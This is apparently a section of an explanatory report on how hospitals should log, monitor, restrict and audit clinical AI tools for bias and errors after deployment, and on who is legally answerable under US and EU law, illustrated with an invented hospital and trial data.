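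Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77; 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 90 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 585. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

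Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and more often rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes as good when the officer had used the tool. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and running the language model cost about four US cents per patient.

The officers often failed to act on good warnings. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. That is far more than the 23% in which the advice was ignored, so many of the partial responses must have left out something important.

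The trial tested the AI's ordinary performance, not planted errors or biased outputs. The researchers found no sign that the tool's effect differed by patients' sex or age, but with fewer than 200 treatment failures they could easily have missed a difference.

Reversing the roles also gives the AI the clinician's opinion, which commit-first review should withhold. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that Lopez and colleagues found easiest to mislead. AI Consult also depends on what the clinician writes down. The alert about the baby's heart was possible only because somebody had recorded his heart rate. If staff take fewer measurements or write shorter notes for patients in one group, the AI will have less to check, and those patients may get green lights because their records are thin.

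## Keeping records, sampling missed cases and deciding when to stop

Once a tool is in use, a hospital can find bias only if it records every reviewed case the same way and later adds what the patient turned out to have. Many hospitals do much less. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those did not continuously check for changes in performance.

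### What to record for each case

| Entry | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| The clinician's first diagnosis, with the time | To see what the tool changed |
| The tool's output, score and version | To tie errors to one version |
| The input data and the equipment that produced them | To trace errors to a scanner, laboratory or file format |
| The final decision and its reason | To separate checked agreement from habit |
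| The later outcome, and how somebody confirmed it | To count errors |
| The patient's group | To compare errors between groups |

Staff easily forget to record the AI's version and the equipment used. In the study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, changing the type of machine doubled the share of women the AI recalled. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out in a commentary that DERM, a British tool that assesses images of skin lesions for cancer, changed during its own evaluation. If staff don't record the version, nobody can tell whether an old fault has gone or a new one has appeared.

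MedLog, a logging standard released in October 2025, creates a record each time an AI model runs. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) lists its nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's internal working, the output, the outcome and the user's feedback. None is reserved for what the clinician thought before seeing the output, so a hospital that uses commit-first review has to add that entry itself. A log also covers only the tools connected to it, so a doctor who consults a chatbot on her own phone leaves no record.

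### Reading the change from first to final diagnosis

When the outcome is known, each case falls into one of four kinds: the clinician stayed right, went from wrong to right, went from right to wrong, or stayed wrong. Suppose the invented hospital sorts a year's patients with the disease this way.

| First diagnosis → final diagnosis | Group A (800) | Group B (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 540 | 125 |
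| Wrong → right | 150 | 20 |
| Right → wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong → wrong | 90 | 40 |

Clinicians' first diagnoses were right in 70% of cases in each group. Their final diagnoses were right in 86% of group A cases and 72.5% of group B cases. They abandoned 20 of 560 correct first diagnoses (4%) in group A and 15 of 140 (11%) in group B. The hospital should read the 15 group B cases first, because they are the most likely to show clinicians dropping a sound suspicion when the tool raised no flag.

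A change doesn't prove that the tool caused it. A blood result may have arrived between the two entries, so the record needs times and reasons. Patients in the last row are the hardest to find, since the disease appears in neither the clinician's entry nor the final record. The hospital learns of them only if they come back or somebody looks for them.

### Why override rates mislead

Override rates are much easier to collect than outcomes, so managers tend to rely on them. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Such figures could mean that the alerts were poor or that the clinicians were careless.

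A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Singh and colleagues imagine a clinician early in her career who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. A careful clinician with an excellent tool would have the same rate. An override rate that matches the tool's error rate doesn't show that the clinician is overriding the right outputs. The invented hospital's tool is wrong for 10.3% of patients. A clinician who overrode exactly those outputs would be right every time, while one who overrode 10.3% at random would be right for about 82% of patients, which is worse than the tool alone.

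The overall rate also combines decisions about flags with decisions about "no disease" results. A perfect reviewer would reject about half of the hospital's flags, because 900 of 1,770 are false alarms, but only 1.6% of the "no disease" results (130 of 8,230). A clinician who rejects many flags and accepts every "no disease" result can therefore have a respectable overall rate while catching none of the missed cases.

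The reason for an override matters as much as the count. Singh and colleagues distinguish five:

- the clinician knows something that the tool doesn't
- she has the same information and disagrees
- she agrees but has no time to act
- a local protocol requires something else
- she lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice

Only the second reason is a direct judgement that the tool was wrong given the information it had. The scheme comes from work on chronic disease and is still being validated, but a hospital could list the five reasons in a menu on the override screen.

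Later events can also reverse the judgment of an override. Noori and colleagues describe a monitoring tool for tetanus in a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City. For one patient, a study doctor dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the disease became severe. At least 20 other alerts for this patient were false, so his doubts were understandable. Without the outcomes, the responses to both groups of alerts would look alike in the log.

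*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, and checking that reviewers have the time and authority to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring clinicians to explain why they agree or disagree with an output, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. It also recommends training clinicians with outputs known to be wrong. These cases measure scrutiny more directly than an override rate does, because the hospital knows in advance which outputs should be rejected.

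### Recommendations that never appear

A clinician can't override a recommendation that she never sees. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. Suppose 35 of 50 doctors reject a correct treatment recommendation because they have never carried out the treatment. If the developer retrains the tool on their overrides, it will stop recommending the treatment. The overrides will then stop, and the drop in the override rate will look like an improvement.

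A tool that misses disease in one group has the same lack of alerts from the start. It doesn't flag the 50 missed patients in group B, so they don't appear in a count of rejected alerts. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally presenting recommendations that the tool now rates as unlikely, and tracking those it has stopped making. For a diagnostic tool, the equivalent is to test some of the patients it has cleared.

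### Sampling the patients the tool cleared

Doctors usually order the confirming test for patients the tool flags. This causes verification bias, the distortion that arises when a tool's result influences who gets the confirming test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that confirming only positive results makes sensitivity look too high. Thyroid research has a related problem. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* notes that tissue confirmation generally exists only for nodules that surgeons removed, so the figures leave out patients whose doctors chose to wait.

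If the invented hospital confirmed only flagged patients, it would record 720 diseased patients in group A and 150 in group B, all of them flagged, so measured sensitivity would be 100% in both groups. If a fifth of the missed patients later returned and got a diagnosis, measured sensitivity would be 98% in group A and 94% in group B, a gap of four points when the true gap is 15.

To find missed cases, the hospital has to give the reference test to a random sample of cleared patients, because clinicians would otherwise pick the patients who looked ill. If 3.0% of cleared patients in group B and 1.2% in group A had the disease, testing 300 from each group would find about nine cases in B and four in A. Even if the true rates were equal, chance would split 13 cases at least that unevenly about one time in four.

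The hospital would need to sample about 1,000 patients from each group for 80% power, according to the formula used for the test before use. It would find about 30 cases in one group and 12 in the other. The group B sample would include 60% of all the group B patients whom the tool clears in a year.

The hospital must then scale each count up to the whole cleared group. Thirty cases among 1,000 sampled patients imply about 50 among the 1,670 cleared in group B, and 12 imply about 79 among the 6,560 cleared in group A. Adding the flagged cases gives the correct sensitivities, 75% for group B and 90% for group A. If an analyst pooled the sampled and flagged cases without scaling up, the figures would be 83% and 98%. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* addresses this error, which its research team kept finding in its own and its collaborators'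 work.

Scaling up also magnifies the effect of chance. In a sample of 300 from group A, each missed case found represents 22 patients. Finding two cases instead of four would put estimated sensitivity at 94%, and finding six would put it at 85%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that statistical corrections fail when a study contains few missed cases, as this sample does.

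The hospital should compare sensitivity between groups, not only the rate of disease among cleared patients, because that rate also differs when the disease is more common in one group. If sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both groups, 1.2% of cleared patients have the disease when a tenth of the group has it, and 2.7% when a fifth does. This difference looks almost exactly like the bias in the invented hospital.

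Testing 2,000 people to find 42 cases puts a heavy burden on the other 1,958, especially if the test is a biopsy. A hospital can justify it for a blood test or a repeat scan. If the test is riskier, the hospital can instead check a disease registry a year later or have a specialist reread the stored images.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* describes two cheaper methods that the DERM service used. A second reader reviewed cases that the tool had discharged, and the team counted a cancer as missed if the patient came back with it within six months. A panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert then looked for the cause of each miss. A patient with a slow-growing cancer may take longer than six months to return, and a second reader may make the same mistakes as the tool. In their *Response* to Anderson and his co-authors,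 the DERM researchers accept part of the criticism about patients missing from the figures, but report that the tool met its preset targets, including 95% sensitivity for melanoma.

### What a log revealed in Bern

MedLog's most detailed test took place in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. A tool called BEACON estimates every five minutes whether a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. Over 114 days, the log collected 223,840 records on 212 patients.

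Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, when staff are watching the patient closely anyway, and the team stopped sending those alarms to doctors. Doctors no longer see these alarms, so the stored predictions are the only way to check whether any were right.

The second finding was a problem that doctors could not see at the bedside. Noori and colleagues found that, among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's average risk score varied with the age of the last lactate test, a blood test for poor circulation. The average was 0.18 when the test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor would read the low score as good news, although it reflected old data. Earlier tests on stored records had reported only a minor effect, but they had left out the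 periods with missing measurements, where the problem arises.

Alarms also seemed to lead doctors to test more. The chance of a new lactate test was 74% in the four hours after an alarm, against 60% in comparable periods without one. The researchers caution that doctors may have independently noticed the same deterioration that set off the alarm. If alarms do prompt tests, patients without an alarm get fewer tests, so their data get older and their scores fall further. If staff already tested one group less often, this loop could widen the gap, though the Bern team did not examine that.

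A hospital can catch some faults of this kind by monitoring the model's inputs, before any outcome is known. In mid-2023, Clalit, an Israeli health service, noticed a shift in the values of one blood test used by a model that predicts hospital admission. Clalit's laboratories had switched to a new test kit that March.

### A running-sum chart, step by step

The Bern team also compared BEACON's AUROC between the sexes. It was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men for failing circulation, and 0.87 in women and 0.89 in men for failing breathing. To see whether the gap was changing, they used a running-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small excesses that would each look like chance.

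Suppose the invented hospital has replaced its tool with a better one, whose sensitivity is usually two points lower in group B. To keep the example simple, suppose also that it learns every diagnosis. With about 50 diseased group B patients a quarter, chance alone moves the measured gap by about five points (its standard deviation). The hospital then proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the gap for the quarter.
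2. Subtract the usual gap of 2 points and an allowance of 2.5 points, half the standard deviation.
3. Add the result to the previous running sum.
4. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Investigate if the sum passes 20 points, four standard deviations.

| Quarter | Gap (points) | Gap minus 4.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
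| 4 | 12 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 14 | 9.5 | 21.5 |

The chart gives a warning in the fifth quarter. A simpler rule that warned only when a single gap was three standard deviations above the usual one (17 points) would not have done so in any quarter.

With these settings and normally distributed noise, the chart gives a false warning about once in 340 readings. On average, it takes between three and four quarters to detect a lasting increase of ten points, and about two years to detect one of five points. A lower warning line would shorten the delay but cause more false warnings. Roy and colleagues, who applied the method to gaps in error rates, report both the delay and the false-warning rate, and call their work an initial probe. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tested such a chart on sensitivity by subgroup, but only in simulations.

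In Bern, each reading covered 18 days. The sex gap for failing circulation peaked at 0.311 in early February 2026, and the running sum reached 0.231, just over the warning line of 0.225. It then fell back, and Noori and colleagues think the spike came from small numbers of patients. The warning line was unreliable because they had estimated the usual gap and its standard deviation from only two readings.

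A more basic weakness of the chart is that it detects only change, so if a tool is biased from its first day, the bias becomes part of the "usual gap". The original tool in the invented hospital, with its steady gap of 15 points, would probably never cross the line. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore sets out two tests, one against the tool's earlier performance and one against a fixed minimum. The hospital needs both, and should take the minimum from what the board decided before the tool went into use.

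### Gaps in tools already in use

In Bern, monitoring of a real deployment found a difference between groups, though the finding rests on 64 women. A team can easily dismiss such a difference, as happened at another hospital with P-WIN, a tool that predicts sudden deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. *P-WIN deployment* reports that the tool detected 83% of these events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the paper concludes that the tool "exhibited fairness". But the interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the data fit a very large gap as well as a negligible one. A gap of 26 points should have led to an investigation and more data.

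Sometimes outsiders find the problem. Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a model called REACH VET to identify veterans at risk of suicide, about 6,700 a month. The Markup (2024) published an investigation by The Fuller Project, a newsroom, which found that the model prioritized White men and did not factor in sexual violence, which affects a far larger share of women than of men. The department launched a new version in 2025. According to Military.com's *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner as risk factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Only a group test can show whether its errors are now more equal.

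Updating a tool doesn't reliably close a gap in performance between patient groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data to predict complications after surgery, then tested them on ten further years of veterans' records, covering 1.74 million operations in all. No clinician used these research models. For pneumonia, accuracy fell faster in Black patients than in White patients, and updates improved it for both groups without closing the gap. The risk estimates for men also became less reliable, which narrowed the gap between men and women. On a chart of the gap alone, this would have looked like progress. Updating the model then helped men more than women, and the gap returned. A hospital should therefore plot each group's sensitivity beside the gap and test the groups again after every update.

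### When to investigate, restrict or withdraw the tool

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the monitoring framework at Stanford Health Care. Each plan names the measures, the review dates, the person who must act and the action to take. Writing this down in advance matters because a tool in daily use has defenders, and a worrying result can always be put off until the next quarter's figures. The invented hospital might adopt these rules:

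| Finding | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The running sum crosses its line, or several missed cases share a cause | Investigate within two weeks; the tool stays on | The tool's clinical owner |
| The best estimate of the gap exceeds the board's limit, and the data are sound | Stop relying on the tool's clearances in the affected group | The clinical owner, at once; the oversight committee confirms |
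| Sensitivity is below the minimum in every group, or outputs change and nobody can say why | Withdraw the tool | Any senior clinician on duty can suspend it; only the committee can restart it |

The second rule uses the best estimate, whether or not it is statistically significant. At a gap of 15 points, each month of delay means about four missed cases in group B, two or three of which would have been caught at group A's sensitivity. Restricting the tool therefore takes less evidence than approving it, which required the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit. Both standards put the burden of proof on the tool, but this one will sometimes restrict a sound tool.

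A hospital that restricts the tool for one group should rarely switch it off for that group. If clinicians working alone would find only 60% of diseased patients in group B, removing a tool that finds 75% would raise the missed cases from 50 to 80 a year. It is safer to keep acting on the tool's flags and to examine the unflagged patients as if there were no tool. About 1,670 people a year would then need full examinations, which the hospital needs to budget for before the rule takes effect.

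Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model that was temporarily disabled after its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends having a plan for returning to the previous version and validating a suspended tool again before switching it back on. Staff must still be able to work without the tool.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner and an oversight body that includes data, safety and legal experts. The vendor may supply updates and documents, but the hospital keeps its own record of the installed version and decides whether to use it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations give each tool a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist, but that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. A hospital without those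 resources should run fewer tools, because an owner needs monitoring data to act on.

Noori and colleagues warn that developers or clinicians could reduce the recorded number of harmful events by narrowing what they log, without improving the tool. The oversight committee should therefore define in advance which events must be logged, and have someone outside the tool's team draw the sample of cleared patients.

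### Finding the patients already missed

Restricting or withdrawing a tool protects future patients, but patients it has already cleared still believe they are healthy. The hospital can use the version entry in the log to find when the fault began, and the group and output entries to identify whom it may have affected. Without these entries, the hospital would have to recall everybody.

The group B list from one year of using the original tool has 1,670 names, and about one in 33 of these people has the disease. The hospital can start with patients whose scores were just too low to be flagged and those whose clinician initially suspected the disease. It should check death records and other hospitals' diagnoses before it sends letters.

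The board also has to decide whether to recall group A, where the tool missed 80 patients, more than in group B. Finding one of them would take about 82 tests. Recalling group B first is defensible, because each test there is two and a half times as likely to find somebody who is ill. If the hospital recalls nobody from group A, it should record that decision and the reason, because it is leaving 80 people with an undiagnosed disease that testing could find.

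## Who is answerable for the review under law and in court

In the United States, device law determines which tools a regulator examines, civil rights law requires hospitals to look for discrimination, and malpractice law lets patients sue when a tool wrongly clears them. The European Union has adopted oversight duties for developers and hospitals, but they do not yet apply to medical devices.

### When US law relies on the clinician's own review

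Some decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so its developer doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance last revised on 29 January, explains the four conditions that Congress set for this exemption. Software must meet all of them:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or sensors.
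2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes software that reads X-rays, skin photographs or heart tracings. The haematologist's cell counter is therefore a device, however good its explanations are. A language model that suggests possible diagnoses from typed symptoms and blood results can qualify for the exemption. If it gives only one diagnosis because only one is clinically appropriate, it fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules then.

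Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, as is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Software that estimates longer-term risk from the same data may be exempt. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA still has not defined "time critical".

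The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating which patients the software is for, listing its inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show the clinician any missing or corrupted data. Developers of an opaque model can do most of this, because they can list its inputs and report test results without being able to trace its reasoning.

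The harder requirement is to let the clinician learn which key variables influenced a tool's suggestions. One of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the fourth condition partly because it does not do this. A developer could provide feature scores or a written rationale, but these may not reflect what drove the output, and the FDA does not specify how accurate such an explanation must be. If a tool fails the test, the developer can still sell it, but as a device under FDA oversight.

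The mammogram tool also fails because its developer withheld details such as the ethnicity of the patients in its data. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to see which groups the developer tested and where performance was untested or highly variable. The fourth condition therefore addresses bias only through disclosure. It does not require the developer to test performance by group, and it sets no limit on how much performance can differ between groups.

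The exemption depends on the clinician's review replacing the regulator's. That is reasonable for single errors that she can check against the record, but not for bias. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. When the software raises no flag, the clinician may have no recommendation whose basis she could review. A hospital should therefore test exempt tools at least as carefully as those the FDA has cleared.

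The rules may change for language models. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper, not yet a rule, about devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says in its response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), that the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do.

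### The US duty to look for discrimination

US civil rights law addresses bias more directly. Section 92.210 of the federal health regulations applies to hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funding. The section, titled *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars them from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools. They also have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

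The Office for Civil Rights at HHS, the US health department, enforces the rule and explained "reasonable efforts" in a letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). To find a risk, a hospital might ask vendors for a list of inputs, search the medical literature, or check whether a tool's output changes with the patient's recorded race or sex (a swap test). To reduce a risk, it might audit the tool in real use, train staff, or have a qualified person review and override the tool's decisions. The office expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice.

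A hospital can do all this with an opaque model, because none of it requires following the model's reasoning. But the suggested measures are not equally useful against bias. An audit can reveal bias if it compares groups, but a hospital that chose only human review from the office's list might satisfy an investigator without finding the bias.

The duty to identify tools also has a gap, because it covers only those that use a protected characteristic as an input. A language model that reads clinical notes will usually receive the patient's age and sex, so it is usually covered. An image model that receives only the scan may not be, even if it works much less well for one group. The office seems to have taken a broader view in 2025. Its letter says that some tools, such as pulse oximeters, may need mitigation because they can overestimate blood oxygen in patients of colour, even though an oximeter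 doesn't use race as an input. A hospital could still argue that the regulation's wording excludes such tools, but the general ban on discrimination would apply either way.

The rule remains in force, but its scope is less certain than it was. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest remains in effect. In June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections against race, age and disability discrimination and the remaining protections against sex discrimination.

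Another change could matter more for algorithms. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule that ends the use of disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. Most biased diagnostic tools do harm in this way. Section 92.210 rests on a law that takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital should ask its lawyers whether an unintended racial gap still counts as discrimination under the general ban. The separate duties to identify and reduce risks do not require proof that anyone intended harm.

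A hospital might also worry that a group test will create evidence against it. The civil rights office considers whether a hospital had notice of a problem, and a written report of a 15-point gap counts as notice. But the office also considers whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, so avoiding the test is also risky. That risk is lowest for image-only tools, if the duty to identify risks does not cover them.

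### What the EU will require, and when

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer and the hospital. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

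Under Article 26, the hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the developer and the authorities. But restricting the tool for one group of patients may be safer than suspending it altogether.

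These duties do not yet bind hospitals that use AI medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by the end of July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Act's own list, which includes emergency patient triage. The duties may change again before they apply, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a pending proposal to make the EU's medical device laws the main framework for these tools.

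An opaque model can probably comply with Article 14, because an overseer who knows how often similar outputs are wrong can interpret an output correctly without tracing how the model produced it. A developer that supplied only a heat map and a stop button would have a weaker case for compliance.

Article 14 does less to address bias because it focuses on what an individual overseer can notice. The monitoring duty in Article 26 could reveal a gap between groups, but only if the hospital chooses to compare them. To do that, the hospital must be able to use records of who belongs to which group. Orrick reports that the amending law extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may make the comparison easier.

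### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with the AI

Under existing US malpractice law, a patient can sue without any new AI rules, and a jury may have to decide whether the doctor was careless. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how a doctor's use of AI affects that judgement. They gave 1,334 US adults a written case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

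In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a vendor of radiology software, reports that in the same study 50.0% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. In the cancer case, it reports 63.5% when the AI missed the cancer and 78.7% when the AI flagged it.

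The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the increase came from the AI's contrary answer. It is less certain that the radiologist gained some protection when the AI made the same mistake. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each version had about 130 of them, and chance could easily produce the difference between 56% and 50%.

Some participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In the brain-bleed case, this lowered the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, even though the AI had flagged the bleed. At the invented hospital, 51% of the tool's flags are false alarms, so a clinician there could give a jury nearly the same figure, provided the hospital had measured it. She would presumably have no such defence if the tool's flags were almost always right.

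The participants read a short summary, while a real jury hears experts from both sides and has to reach a verdict together, so these percentages are not the chances of losing a lawsuit. The cases also involved only missed disease, so no participant judged a radiologist who had acted on a false positive from the AI and sent a healthy patient for a harmful procedure.

### Credit for reading the scan twice

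The same team then tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient had a brain scan for a suspected stroke, and the AI flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. Doctors gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury.

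In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it both before and after. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, although he was just as wrong and the patient was just as badly hurt.

The second version is close to commit-first review, which has hardly changed final accuracy in trials. Participants may therefore have rewarded a procedure that looks careful but doesn't find more disease. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability, and that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower liability.

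The record of a first opinion can also be used against the clinician. At the invented hospital, clinicians wrote down the right diagnosis for 35 diseased patients in a year and then abandoned it. In court, each of those entries would be evidence that the doctor had suspected the disease. Some clinicians may respond by making their first entries vague, which would ruin the record for finding out what the tool changed. A hospital should discuss this with its lawyers and clinicians before introducing commit-first review.

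### Why the legal risk favours deference and extra tests

A radiologist who knows these results has good reason not to overrule a flag. If she wrongly overrules it, the record shows that she rejected a warning. Wrongly accepting it usually leads to another test, and the patient is unlikely to sue over a scan that found nothing. She can protect herself by agreeing with the AI or by ordering a test whenever she disagrees.

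The second response can be good medicine when the test is cheap and safe. At the invented hospital, testing every flagged patient would mean testing 900 healthy people a year. If the test were a biopsy, some of them would suffer complications that a clinician confident enough to dismiss the flag could have spared them.

The legal pressure is weakest where a biased tool may do most of its harm. If the tool and the clinician both miss a patient's disease, the case resembles the version in which the AI and the radiologist made the same mistake. The jurors were more lenient in that version than when the AI had raised a flag. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the clinician a strong reason to look again at flagged patients and less reason to recheck the others. A patient who was never diagnosed may not know there is anything to sue over, and he cannot know that the tool misses more people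 like him.

### The call for a liability shield

In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, called for a liability shield for doctors. Much of the case for such protection comes from the jury experiments. Jurors may judge a doctor more harshly for disagreeing with an AI tool, even though she did not design it, cannot inspect its reasoning and often did not choose to use it. If she fears that judgement, she will stop overruling the tool when it is wrong, and patients will lose the benefit of her review.

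The main objection to protecting doctors from liability is that an injured patient with a valid complaint may get nothing unless the law makes the hospital or the developer liable instead. Protection could also weaken the doctor's reason to check the AI's diagnosis, though the evidence on this is thin. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they alone were responsible did not detectably change their accuracy, but reading that in a study is much less frightening than facing a lawsuit.

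The effect of legal protection would depend on what a doctor had to do to qualify. Protecting her whenever she followed the tool would increase the pressure to defer to it. Protecting her whenever she used AI at all would treat careless acceptance the same as careful disagreement. A better version would protect a doctor who recorded her own opinion, checked the tool's claims against the patient's record and gave a specific reason for her decision, whether or not she agreed with the tool. The patient could still sue the hospital and the developer. Even under this version, doctors might complete the steps mechanically to qualify.

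### Blame without the means to oversee

Besides the size of the legal risk, critics of human oversight object that naming a clinician as overseer protects the institution. The hospital buys the tool, sets the number of patients per shift and decides whether to measure errors by group. The clinician has only a few minutes to review an output she cannot trace, but she becomes responsible for the decision when she signs off on it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person in this position is a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

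The objection is strongest for bias. It is fair to blame an overseer only for what she could have found, and no clinician at the invented hospital could have found the gap between groups from her own patients. Holding a clinician responsible for the gap would punish her without fixing the tool.

Patients need a person who will answer to them, someone who knows their case and can tell them what went wrong and what happens next. A software company cannot do that at the bedside. If everyone involved shares responsibility, each may assume that someone else has checked. In Liu and Wu's study, physicians who shared responsibility with the AI's developers were less accurate, which is a slight hint of this danger, though the difference could be due to chance.

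Both arguments can be right, because answering to a patient is different from being at fault. The clinician can explain the decision, arrange the next test and report the error even when somebody else caused it. Fault should depend on what each party could have known and done.

| | What they can find out | What they should be at fault for |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | What the patient's record shows, and any warnings on the screen | Ignoring evidence or a warning that she had time to check |
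| Hospital | Errors across all its patients, and how much time reviewers have | Failing to compare groups, to tell clinicians the results or to act on them |
| Developer | How the tool was built, and reports from every hospital using it | Hiding a known weakness, or changing the tool without notice |

Suppose a group B patient at the invented hospital goes home undiagnosed. If his notes showed nothing unusual and nobody had told the clinician that 3.0% of unflagged patients in his group have the disease, she did nothing wrong, but the hospital is at fault if it could have measured that figure and chose not to. If the figure was on her screen, his symptoms fitted the disease, and she had time to order the test, she is at least partly at fault.

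Courts do not have to divide fault this way, even if a hospital's policy does. The hospital can make the division easier to defend by recording what each clinician saw, how much time she had, and what the hospital already knew about the tool's errors. Those records may also show that the hospital was at fault.
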